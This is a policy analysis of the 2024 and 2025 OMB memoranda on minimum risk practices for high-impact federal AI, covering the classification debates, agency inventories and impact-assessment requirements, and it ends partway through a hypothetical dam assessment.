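# Federal minimum practices for safety-impacting government AI and how agencies carried them out

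## Where the rules came from and how they are built

The federal minimum practices for AI are steps that US government agencies must take when they use artificial intelligence in decisions that seriously affect people's safety or rights. An agency must document the system's purpose and risks, test it, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep people accountable for the results. If the agency does not take these steps, it must stop using the AI.

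The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that carries out a President's policies for running the government itself. Young (2024), OMB's director under President Biden, issued them on March 28, 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which OMB numbered M-24-10 (the 2024 memo). Vought (2025), Young's successor under President Trump, replaced that memo on April 3, 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (the 2025 memo).

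*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) explains that OMB has a budget arm, a management arm and an arm that reviews legislation. The management arm regularly issues memos on how agencies should buy and run technology. These memos bind the agencies, but they are not statutes, and a later director can withdraw one with another memo. Both AI memos also state that they create no rights or obligations for the public.

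Agencies needed rules of this kind because they were already using AI widely, for purposes with very different stakes. By the end of 2024 they had reported more than two thousand uses. The Department of the Interior uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to estimate which veterans are at risk of suicide. Concern about the more serious uses had been building since 2014, when a coalition of civil rights groups published principles for what people then called big data. Two years later, ProPublica found racial bias in the errors of a tool that courts used to assess defendants before trial. General federal policies on privacy, security and information technology applied to AI as to any software, but they did not address the particular risk of officials relying on a model's output. OMB's November 2020 memo on AI covered only AI outside the federal government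 and expressly excluded the government's own use.

### From principles to binding rules

The first government-wide order on the subject, Executive Order 13960, came in December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Published on December 8 (Federal Register, 2020), it set nine principles for agency AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. Each agency had to name a responsible official and list its AI uses every year. The order also contained an early form of the stop-use rule. Within 120 days of finishing its list, an agency had to plan either to bring each application into line with the order or to retire it. But agencies only had to "strive" to carry out these plans, using existing resources, and the order did not explain how to show that a system was accurate enough.

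Later the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020, which gave OMB 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI. The deadline fell in September 2021, and OMB missed it by two and a half years. In December 2022, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. It directed OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing the guidance and made the yearly lists a statutory requirement.

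The practical content came largely from earlier federal guidance. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding white paper. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. A technical companion described what an organisation would have to do to follow each one. Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed OMB to require minimum practices for government AI that affects rights or safety, drawing where appropriate on the Blueprint and on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

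Friedler and Selbst argue that the Blueprint influenced the 2024 memo more than NIST's framework did. NIST's framework lets each organisation decide which risks matter and how much risk to accept. The Blueprint and the memo both specify in advance which harms matter, and they define effects on rights under nearly the same three headings: civil rights, equal opportunity, and access to important services. Their passages on testing share whole sentences. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so the article is partly about Friedler's own work, but readers can check the matching passages.

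OMB published a draft two days after Executive Order 14110, so work on it had begun well before. OMB received 208 written comments and issued the final memo the following March. In January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and on January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "dominance" in AI the national policy and gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo. The 2025 memo is that revision. Executive Order 13960, the oldest of these orders, has remained in force through both changes of administration.

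### What Congress requires and what only a memo requires

The statutes require less than the memos do. Congress ordered OMB to issue guidance and update it periodically. Every two years until 2036, agencies must publish compliance plans explaining how they will follow the guidance. They must also publish inventories of their AI uses, but only for five years, so that duty lapses around the start of 2028.

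The memos contain the minimum practices, the categories of AI they apply to, the waivers, and the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant AI. They also require agencies to have a Chief AI Officer, as Executive Order 14110 did until Trump revoked the order. A future OMB could therefore rewrite or cut back most of the system without a vote in Congress, though it would still have to give agencies some kind of guidance.

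During the comment period, one commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI. OMB's reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited three legal grounds for that power. The AI in Government Act directs OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI. The Advancing American AI Act directs it to find a way to address "any other issue or concern" relevant to appropriate use. Older law also lets OMB set binding policy on government information technology.

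These are broad grants of authority, and OMB cited no clause in which Congress told agencies to stop using non-compliant AI. The second ground, the "any other issue" clause, is also temporary, because its subsection expires under the U.S. Code in December 2027, five years after enactment. Unless Congress renews it, the stop-use rule will then rest on the other two grounds.

### What counts as AI

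Both memos borrow their definition from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, because the AI in Government Act does the same. The definition covers:

- systems that handle varied and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that improve as they learn from data;
- software or hardware that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, communication or movement;
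- systems built to think or act like a person, neural networks included;
- techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task;
- systems built to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to reach a goal.

The list is open to argument on its own, so OMB added notes on how to interpret it. Most importantly, the 2024 memo and its successor treat no system as "too simple" to qualify, whatever its type of model or amount of data. Logistic regression therefore counts. This long-established statistical method multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Friedler and Selbst give the example of the Care Assessment Needs score, a set of such models that Veterans Affairs uses to rank patients by risk. A definition limited to large neural networks would have excluded it. Human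 oversight does not exempt a system from the definition either.

The definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It also excludes robotic process automation, which is software that repeats clerical steps exactly as someone performed them. Some commenters asked OMB to include automated decision systems by name, but OMB refused, saying that such systems do not always use AI. As a result, if a rule-based program and one with learned weights both rejected the same benefit claim, the outcome for the applicant would be the same, but the memo would cover only the second program. There is a case for this distinction, since officials can read a written rule but usually have to test learned weights to find out how they behave.

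### The offices, the inventory and the stop-use rule

The rules apply to a use case, which is one AI application used for one purpose. The same model can therefore be subject to the minimum practices in one office but not in another. OMB took this approach because it reasoned that risk depends heavily on context.

Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer, who may be an existing official such as the Chief Information Officer. The officer maintains the agency's inventory, a yearly public list of its AI use cases. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to produce one. The officer also oversees compliance and can grant a waiver, a written decision that excuses one use case from one or more of the practices. The larger agencies, which are listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs the board and the Chief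 AI Officer is vice-chair, so AI risks come before an official with authority over the whole department.

The minimum practices apply only to use cases in which, broadly, the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. The 2024 memo divided these into safety-impacting AI and rights-impacting AI. Both had to follow a common set of practices, and rights-impacting AI had to follow additional ones. Vought's 2025 memo has a single category, high-impact AI, and one list of seven practices. Under the 2024 memo, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply "or else stop using" the AI. The 2025 memo gave them 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place, and told them to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. The order to stop applies only to the AI functionality, so an agency can keep the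 rest of the system running.

OMB chose a single risk threshold over the graded tiers that some commenters preferred and that the European Union's AI Act uses, saying a single threshold was more streamlined. In Canada, government departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines how much review a system needs and who must approve it. Mitigation measures lower the score, so a department can offset one risk with a safeguard against another. In contrast, under the OMB memos, a strong result on one practice does not excuse an agency from another.

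Friedler and Selbst call documents like these "intermediate instruments" because the documents turn broad principles into tasks that agencies with very different missions can carry out. OMB's small technical office could not inspect thousands of use cases, and it lacks the medical or policing knowledge to judge many of them. The memos therefore mostly prescribe procedures. For instance, an agency must test its AI, but neither memo sets a maximum error rate.

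### What changed between the two memos

In the table, "softened" means a duty remains, but in weaker or narrower wording. The duties in the last five rows applied only to rights-impacting AI under the 2024 memo.

| Practice in the 2024 memo | Counterpart in the 2025 memo | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | Same duty, plus a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk | Kept |
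| Testing in conditions close to real use | Testing before deployment that reflects expected real-world outcomes | Softened |
| Independent evaluation of the assessment and test results | Comments on the assessment from an uninvolved reviewer in the agency | Softened |
| Ongoing monitoring, with human review and fresh tests at least yearly | Testing and periodic human review "where feasible" | Softened |
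| Mitigation of new risks, or an end to use | Same duty in fewer words | Kept |
| Operator training | Same duty | Kept |
| Human oversight of significant decisions, with a fail-safe where people cannot step in at once | "Suitable" oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable | Softened |
| Public notice and plain-language documentation | None, though the inventory remains | Dropped |
| Tests for disparities between groups, and mitigation of discrimination | Attention to unlawful discrimination in the assessment and monitoring | Softened |
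| Consultation with affected communities and the public | An option to submit feedback, where appropriate | Softened |
| Notice to people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | None | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Same duty, now for all high-impact AI | Kept |
| A way to opt out in favour of a human | None, except in pilots where possible | Dropped |

Friedler and Selbst conclude that more stayed the same than changed. The new memo is about a third shorter, but it keeps the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventory and the stop-use rule. They attribute this partly to the statutes and Executive Order 13960, which tied both administrations to similar principles, and partly to the fact that some officials who worked on AI policy in Trump's second term had done so in earlier administrations. They also think that a government of this size needs some such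 document to function.

That judgement is sound for the structure of the rules but less reassuring about their strength. Ten of the thirteen practices survive, six of them in weaker form.

Friedler and Selbst themselves make two exceptions. One is a shift towards general risk regulation, in which an agency manages a system's overall hazard and has fewer obligations to each person the system affects. The merger of the two categories and the cuts to the required practices both suggest this shift. All three of the dropped practices either told people about the AI or gave them a choice about it. Appeals remain, and now extend to AI that affects only safety, but people who never learn that AI contributed to a decision will find it hard to contest the AI's role.

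The other exception is that equity gets less attention. The 2025 memo drops the words "equity" and "bias". The 2024 memo required agencies to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination "or harmful bias", whereas the 2025 memo refers to violations of existing law and calls for "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst concede that some passages may have been cut because the merged category made them redundant. But they think the narrowing was probably deliberate, and point to Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 2025, which rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects without any intent. Algorithmic discrimination is usually of this kind, so an agency that follows the order may look for very little of it.

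## Deciding which systems are covered

An agency takes four steps to decide whether the minimum practices apply to a use case. It first checks whether the purpose is on OMB's list of uses that count as high-impact unless the agency documents otherwise. It then asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action, and whether that decision or action significantly affects rights or safety. Finally, it records the result. If the agency determines that the use case is not high-impact, it does not have to follow any of the seven practices for that use case.

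### The definitions

Under Young's 2024 memo, agencies asked about safety and rights separately. AI was safety-impacting if its output either caused an action directly or was a principal basis for a decision, and that action or decision could significantly affect the safety of:

- human life or well-being, including mental health;
- the climate or environment;
- critical infrastructure, including voting systems;
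- strategic assets or resources, such as high-value property and classified information.

AI counted as rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, and that decision or action had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.

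Under Vought's 2025 memo, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests: civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programs; access to critical government services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets.

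The definition no longer includes the environment or the word "potential", which in 2024 made clear that a decision could count because of what might go wrong. A literal reader could now argue that a reliable safety system has no significant effect on anyone's safety in ordinary use. That reading is hard to defend because the list of presumed purposes still includes equipment that would be dangerous if it failed.

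### The presumed lists

The 2024 memo had two lists of fourteen entries each, one for safety and one for rights, with health care on both. The 2025 memo has a single list of fifteen. Its main safety purposes are:

- **Infrastructure:** safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and government facilities, emergency services, fire safety, food safety and traffic control. The 2024 list named dams, electrical grids, water systems and nuclear reactors.
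- **Robots and vehicles:** physical movements of robots, vehicles, craft or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people.
- **Hazardous substances:** the transport, safety, design, development or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents.
- **Engineering:** the design, construction or testing of equipment and public infrastructure whose failure would put people at significant risk.
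- **Health care:** the medically relevant functions of medical devices, along with diagnosis, treatment, patient risk assessment and the allocation of care under public insurance.
- **Force:** attack or active defence that could cause significant injury.

The other entries mostly concern rights. They include face recognition and crime forecasting by police, risk assessments of foreign nationals, eligibility for benefits, fraud detection, and federal hiring and firing.

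OMB removed several purposes from its list in 2025, including election integrity, industrial emissions, detecting emotions or deception, monitoring students, and recommendations about child custody. AI used for these purposes can still be high-impact, since neither memo's list is exhaustive. But it is no longer presumed to be high-impact, so the agency has no presumption to rebut in writing.

A change to the sentence introducing the list may matter more than the deletions. In 2024, a listed purpose triggered the presumption if the agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In 2025, it does so only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. That is also the test for whether the AI is high-impact, so the presumption has become partly circular. An official who thinks a tool is not a principal basis for a decision or action could conclude that the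 presumption never applied and that there is nothing to document.

Under the 2024 memo, the broader wording, "control or significantly influence", brought more systems in for examination, and the narrower wording, "principal basis", determined which of them had to follow the practices. The 2025 memo uses "principal basis" at both stages. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) presents the change as a move from the first test to the second, which is too simple because both of the 2024 definitions already contained "principal basis".

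### What "a principal basis" means

Neither memo defines "a principal basis". The word "a" shows that a decision can have more than one, so an AI output need not be the only reason for the decision, or even the main one. But a footnote to the 2025 memo says that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without meeting the definition of high-impact. The memo also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot exempt a system merely by putting a person at the end of the process.

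To see how the test works, suppose an agency that runs a dam buys a model that predicts the river's flow and calculates how far to open the spillway gates. Opening the gates too late may let water go over the top of the dam, and opening them too far may flood people downstream.

In the first arrangement, the model shows a proposed setting to the engineer on duty, who reads the gauges, consults the operating manual and sets the gates. Under the 2024 memo, the tool was presumed safety-impacting because dams were on the list and the proposal would significantly influence the outcome. Only the Chief AI Officer could have removed it from that category. Under the 2025 memo, an official can write that the model is not a principal basis for the settings because the gauges and the manual justify each one, and the seven practices then no longer apply.

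In the second arrangement, the model's output controls the gate motors directly, while the engineer watches a screen and can step in. Both memos cover the tool despite the engineer's presence.

The model and the river are the same in both cases. In a third, intermediate case, an engineer formally approves every setting but in practice accepts whatever appears on the screen. The agency could describe this arrangement as "the tool proposes gate settings, which the engineer implements" or as "the tool supports the engineer, who sets the gates after reviewing gauge data". Both descriptions might be defensible, but the first suggests a covered system and the second an exempt one.

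### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the most detailed federal answer to this problem. On August 27, 2026, its director, Scott Kupor, sent agencies a memo on how the 2025 rules apply to recruitment. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) describes the test as "functional, not formal". An agency should identify what actually supplies the justification for a decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the justification comes from the official's own judgment. If the official only ratifies the output, it comes from the AI, whatever the written procedure says. By this reasoning, the dam model is still covered by the rules when the engineer accepts every setting.

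OPM applied the test to common hiring tools:

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact when | High-impact when |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | The responsible official reviews and revises the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés against minimum qualifications | The official evaluates the whole application and would reach the same result from the source documents | Officials in practice approve the output without checking the record |
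| Recommending that an applicant be rejected | The official verifies the reasons against the application | The official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers | Nobody can review how the AI produced the score, even if an official certifies it |
| Analysing completed hiring rounds in aggregate | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis | The agency reuses the results in a decision about a particular person |

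OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but they are not OMB rulings, and each agency remains responsible for its own classification. Hiring tools outside the high-impact category must still comply with other laws. For example, agencies must check that the tools apply veterans' preference correctly and that applicants with disabilities can use them. OPM also supplied model wording for the written finding, with blanks for the facts of the workflow and a checkbox at the end.

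OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes résumé screening, under the term "pre-employment screening". OPM nevertheless concluded that it would typically fall outside the high-impact definition if agencies met certain demanding conditions. But if an official reads the whole application, the AI saves only the time spent finding the relevant passages. Officials would save the most time by relying on the summary, which would make the tool high-impact.

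### What counts as a significant effect

The memos define neither "principal basis" nor "significance". Agencies argue less about significance, but they do not seem to apply it evenly. Veterans Affairs classes a voice bot for its call centres as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Labor Department's only high-impact use in April 2026 was a tool that removes personal information from documents, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, in the trade publication FedScoop. Other agencies have not given the high-impact label to tools that score scholarship essays or process reports about children's safety.

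### Removing a presumed system

An agency that wants to exempt a presumed use case must make a written finding, called a determination, that the use case does not meet the definition. OMB relaxed the procedure considerably in 2025.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate the decision | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
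| Evidence | A documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation, with no set contents |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with the scope, justification and evidence | On request |
| Later review | Yearly certification, and reassessment after significant changes | The Chief AI Officer may reopen the question at any time |
| Publication | A summary of each determination and its justification | The same |

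The entry "on request" comes from the main text of the 2025 memo. The table of deadlines at the back of the memo instead has agencies report determinations directly to OMB every year and within 30 days of significant modifications, but the paragraph it cites covers only waivers. OMB's instructions for the next inventory, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), do not resolve this discrepancy. They explain how to report and publish waivers but include no equivalent steps for determinations.

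This gives agencies an odd incentive to determine that a system is not high-impact when they are in doubt, because a determination is much easier to produce than a waiver. A high-impact system needs a waiver to be excused from even one practice. The Chief AI Officer must personally grant the waiver, based on a risk assessment, and certify it again every year. A less senior official can excuse a system presumed to be high-impact from all seven practices by writing a note explaining why it is not. Such a determination is appropriate when the system really does not meet the definition.

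Within an agency, classifying a system starts with the people who run it. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes a checklist, written by the department's High-Impact AI Working Group, for deciding whether a use is high-impact. The chief information officer's staff request the completed checklist when they review AI purchases, and each part of the department identifies its high-impact uses in the yearly inventory. The working group then confirms the classification with the owner of the use case, based on self-reporting. Owners know their systems best, but they would also have to do the extra work that a high-impact classification requires.

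The public record of these decisions is brief. Agencies must state in the inventory whether each individually reported use case is high-impact, but they have to answer the nine questions about risk management only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. An agency that marks a use as not high-impact therefore does not have to report most of the information an outsider would need to judge whether that was correct.

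### How many uses agencies class as high-impact

Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. In 2024 they had classed 351 uses as rights- or safety-impacting, which Brookings put at 16.5 percent of that year's total.

Part of the fall comes from the growth of NASA's inventory rather than from the definition. The inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, largely because NASA began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share in 2025 would have been about 14 percent.

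Brookings also matched more than a thousand uses that appeared in both years under the same agency and name. Of those with a rights or safety label in 2024, 85 percent kept an equivalent label in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. They explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The new memo therefore did not lead agencies to remove most covered systems from the rules, at least among those Brookings could trace.

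A further 110 uses carry a new label, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuilt version of OMB's data, lists these separately from the 445. Agencies therefore decided that about one presumed use was not high-impact for every four they classed as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many of the explanations again depended on "principal basis".

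The share of uses classed as high-impact varies widely between agencies. AI Analytics lists 215 high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs (59 percent of its inventory), 114 at Justice (36 percent) and 55 at Homeland Security (23 percent). Together these make up 86 percent of all high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the largest inventory of any agency, with 447 uses, and classes two of them as high-impact.

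Different missions explain some of this. Much of NASA's AI is still in research, and a hospital system like Veterans Affairs makes more decisions about individual patients than a department that mainly funds and regulates. The low share at HHS is harder to explain, because human health and safety is one of the six interests in the definition. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, the department marked another 13 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. None of the four uses it had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 appeared as high-impact a year later. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about its process.

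One of the four is a system from the software company Palantir. Staff at the Office of Refugee Resettlement use it to extract details about parents from border officials' notices on children separated from their families. HHS labelled the system safety-impacting in 2024, but determined in 2025 that it was not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices". That is a reasonable application of the principal-basis test, since the system extracts facts and does not make decisions. But staff use those facts to check whether information about a separated family is complete, and an extraction error could leave a gap unnoticed.

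Another use concerned reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care. In the 2024 entry, the tool recommended which reports to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact either. If the two entries describe the same project, HHS may have narrowed what the tool does, or only how it describes the tool.

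HHS's position is weakest in the third case. In an earlier entry, the department marked *Scholarship Insight*, a planned tool for reading scholarship essays, as rights-impacting. By 2025 HHS planned for AI to make the "first cut at scoring" the essays, but it did not even list the tool as presumed high-impact. A first score can determine which applicants a person considers seriously, and the definition of high-impact AI includes access to education. The tool was still in development, but the presumption covers expected uses as well as current ones.

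### Changes around the April 2026 deadline

Several agencies changed their classifications around the April 3 deadline, which took the systems concerned out of the rules altogether.

FedScoop reported that the Energy Department had removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft products deployed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into office software, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own assistants. The department did not respond to a request for comment. The Environmental Protection Agency also removed the label from an AI-powered records management system. It told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its use cases, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

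The new labels may well be right, because OMB's reporting instructions treat drafting text and summarising long reports as routine commercial uses that agencies can report in bulk, unless a particular use is high-impact. An office assistant is not a principal basis for a decision until someone uses it to make one. But staff can use such an assistant for almost any purpose, including summarising a safety inspection or comparing job applicants, and one inventory entry for the whole product does not distinguish between these uses. Without a published explanation, an outsider also cannot tell whether an agency changed a label to correct a mistake or to avoid a deadline.

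### The argument over the trigger

Critics think the test exempts too much. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that "principal basis" is "extremely narrow as a definition". Friedler, who had worked on the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that the phrase makes little technical sense because high-impact AI usually works by informing a person. Friedler said it "can be really hard to tell" whether the output is a principal basis, and thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

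Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, raised the same problem after the hiring memo. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without counting as high-impact. The 2025 memo gives this objection some support, because its definition of risk includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision or performs a background task that nobody notices. OMB thus recognised these risks, but they are not enough on their own to trigger the practices.

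The case for a narrow trigger rests on the harm done by applying the practices too widely. Starr argued in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post for OPM, that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An HR employee who tries something new risks accusations of misuse, while the benefits go to other people, so many do nothing. Meanwhile, the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, and applicants take other jobs. A full impact assessment would be hard to justify for Starr's example, a tool that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé for an official who considers the whole application.

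Outside commenters had made related arguments before the first memo took effect. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours lighter regulation, asked OMB to weigh the opportunity costs of the practices. Daniel Ho, Jennifer Pahlka and four colleagues urged tailored solutions in a comment collected in Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance* (2023). By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union asked OMB in its comments on the draft to keep or expand the presumed list and to limit agencies' discretion to avoid the rules (ACLU 2023).

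Friedler's alternative would be easier to apply, but it would cover a great many systems. Software that transcribes an interview or searches past cases is part of a decision-making process, and applying seven practices to every such tool would leave less time for the dangerous ones. The 2024 memo handled this reasonably well. It presumed that a broad list of systems was covered, but it defined coverage narrowly and let a senior official exempt a listed system only with evidence that it fell outside the definition. In 2025, OMB kept the narrow definition but weakened the presumption and the evidence requirement. Restoring those two parts would address much of the criticism without covering every transcription tool.

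An agency would also have better evidence if it measured how often officials depart from a tool's output and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who work without it. Officials might almost always agree with a tool because it is accurate or because nobody is checking it, and the comparison would help to show which. Neither memo requires an agency to collect these figures before declaring that a person's judgment, not the AI's output, is the basis for a decision.

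## The impact assessment and its independent review

An agency must write an impact assessment before it deploys AI for a use it has classed as high-impact. In the assessment, the agency explains what the AI is for, what could go wrong and how it will address those risks. Under Vought's 2025 memo, the assessment has seven parts: purpose and expected benefit, data and model capability, potential impacts, a schedule for reassessment, costs, the results of an independent review, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The separate cost analysis and the signature were new in 2025.

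### What the agency has to write

Under the 2025 wording, the agency begins with the AI's purpose and expected benefit, supported by specific metrics or a qualitative analysis, and must compare the AI with its existing process. Young's 2024 memo called for metrics that the agency could check after deployment, such as waiting times or risk to human life. If the agency could not quantify the benefit, it had to show that AI suited the task better than "alternative strategies", a harder comparison than one with the existing process alone. Software can improve on a poor manual process and still be worse than a cheap repair to that process, but the 2025 wording does not require the agency to consider the repair.

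The part on data summarises the data developers used to design, train and test the system, how they collected and prepared it, and why it suits the purpose. Where relevant, it also describes any information about groups that discrimination law protects. The more detailed 2024 memo required agencies to record where the data came from, whether it was representative, whether it covered the range of inputs the AI might receive in practice, and how they or the vendor had dealt with gaps. An agency that could not get a vendor's data after a reasonable effort had to obtain a description detailed enough to cover these points. The 2025 memo has no such provision for the assessment.

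Both memos also mention target variables, the quantities a model learns to predict. A model that detects leaks in dams, for instance, will probably learn from the leaks inspectors recorded. If the inspectors missed a dam's leak, the data will show that dam as sound, so the model may learn to miss similar leaks, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the problem. The 2024 memo told agencies to choose a target they could measure reliably and that adequately represented the outcome they wanted. The 2025 memo only says that assessments should use target variables that "anticipate real-world outcomes".

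For safety systems, the most important change is in the part of the assessment on potential impacts. The 2024 memo required agencies to identify the people the system would affect most and examine how the AI and the wider system might fail, including through user actions and outside conditions. For AI that controls water treatment, its examples of affected parties were local residents, state, local and tribal governments, and environmental experts. The 2025 memo instead requires agencies to document effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the effects "of using or not using AI", and any planned mitigation.

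The reference to not using AI is a sensible addition, because an old inspection routine also has dangers. But this part of the memo no longer mentions failure modes, or safety at all. The memo's general list of risks does include unsafe outcomes, and a competent engineer would write about them anyway. However, an official who builds a form from the seven parts could include a heading for privacy but none for the ways a dam might fail.

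OMB also removed the 2024 memo's rule that agencies should not use AI whose benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". The 2025 memo says instead that agencies must cease using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The tests differ because an agency may do everything possible to reduce a risk and still be left with too much risk for a small benefit. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026), a comparison of the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the change as a move from a precautionary approach to a trade-off between benefits and risks. The 2025 memo does give more attention to benefits and costs, but the 2024 memo specified that the benefits had to meaningfully outweigh the risks.

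The last two written parts of the assessment cover reassessment and cost. The agency sets its own timetable for reassessment and explains what it will do after a significant modification, meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. The 2024 memo did not include a timetable in the assessment and relied on yearly human reviews instead. The cost analysis covers direct costs and any expected savings, neither of which has to reach a particular level.

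### The reviewer and the person who signs

Neither memo requires a reviewer from outside the agency. The 2024 memo assigned the review to the Chief AI Officer, an AI oversight board or an office that already tested systems. The 2025 memo allows anyone in the agency who was not involved in development to do it. That reviewer may still report to the executive who wants the system, or have the job of promoting AI.

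The review has also become narrower. Under the 2024 requirements, reviewers had to examine both the assessment and the test results and make sure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks. The agency then had to include their evaluation in a release process, such as the Authorization to Operate, the security approval a federal information system needs before it can run. Under the 2025 requirements, the reviewer looks for "concerns or gaps" in the assessment. The agency must attach any comments to the assessment and show them to the person accepting the risk. That person can sign despite the comments and does not have to answer them in writing.

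Agencies have filled in the details differently:

- At the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, the Chief AI Officer or someone the officer designates carries out the evaluation, according to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025).
- The Department of Transportation (2026), in its AI policy, has its chief data and AI officer approve high-impact uses together with privacy, legal and security officials. The same officer manages AI investments and has a duty to "communicate the value of AI". For the Federal Aviation Administration, the officer delegates the approval.
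- In its plan for the 2024 memo, OPM (2024) gave a single advisory group the task to "produce and review" the impact analysis. By the following year a board chaired by the agency's director was reviewing the assessments, as Ashmore (2025), in *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, explains.
- The Labor Department goes further than the memo. If the Chief AI Officer's own staff helped to develop a system, an outside auditor checks that it complies, according to Kuppa (2025), in *Department of Labor Compliance Plan*.

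Labor's rule addresses the problem that the people in an agency who understand AI well enough to review it often work in the same small office as the people who build it. An agency with few specialists may have nobody else to ask.

In the last step, an official signs to accept the risk. The 2025 memo tells agencies to let trained officials do this at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. That person knows the operation and will have to deal with a failure, but also usually gains the most if the project goes ahead. The memo allows one official to identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risk. Because an uninvolved reviewer is the main check on that official, the official's freedom to disregard the review matters more.

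### An assessment for a dam

Suppose an agency wants software to look for leaks in an old earth dam. Engineers now walk the whole dam every week. The software would read pressure and flow sensors every hour and tell the engineers which sections to inspect, and the agency would cut the full walk to once a month. An unflagged section might then go a month without a visit, so the agency classes the software as high-impact. A short version of its assessment might look like this, with invented figures:

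| Part | Entry | Could it stop deployment under the 2025 memo? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | Find leaks sooner. On ten years of past readings, the software flagged 18 of 20 recorded leaks, typically three days before engineers found them. | Not by itself, since the memo sets no minimum benefit |
| Data and model capability | Readings from this dam and two similar ones. None come from a major flood. Sensors in the east section often fail in hard frost. | Only if someone decides that the gaps are too serious |
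| Impacts and mitigation | A missed leak could breach the dam, and 3,000 people live below it. Both missed leaks were in the east section, so engineers will keep walking that section weekly. | Yes, if the agency had no proper way to reduce the risk |
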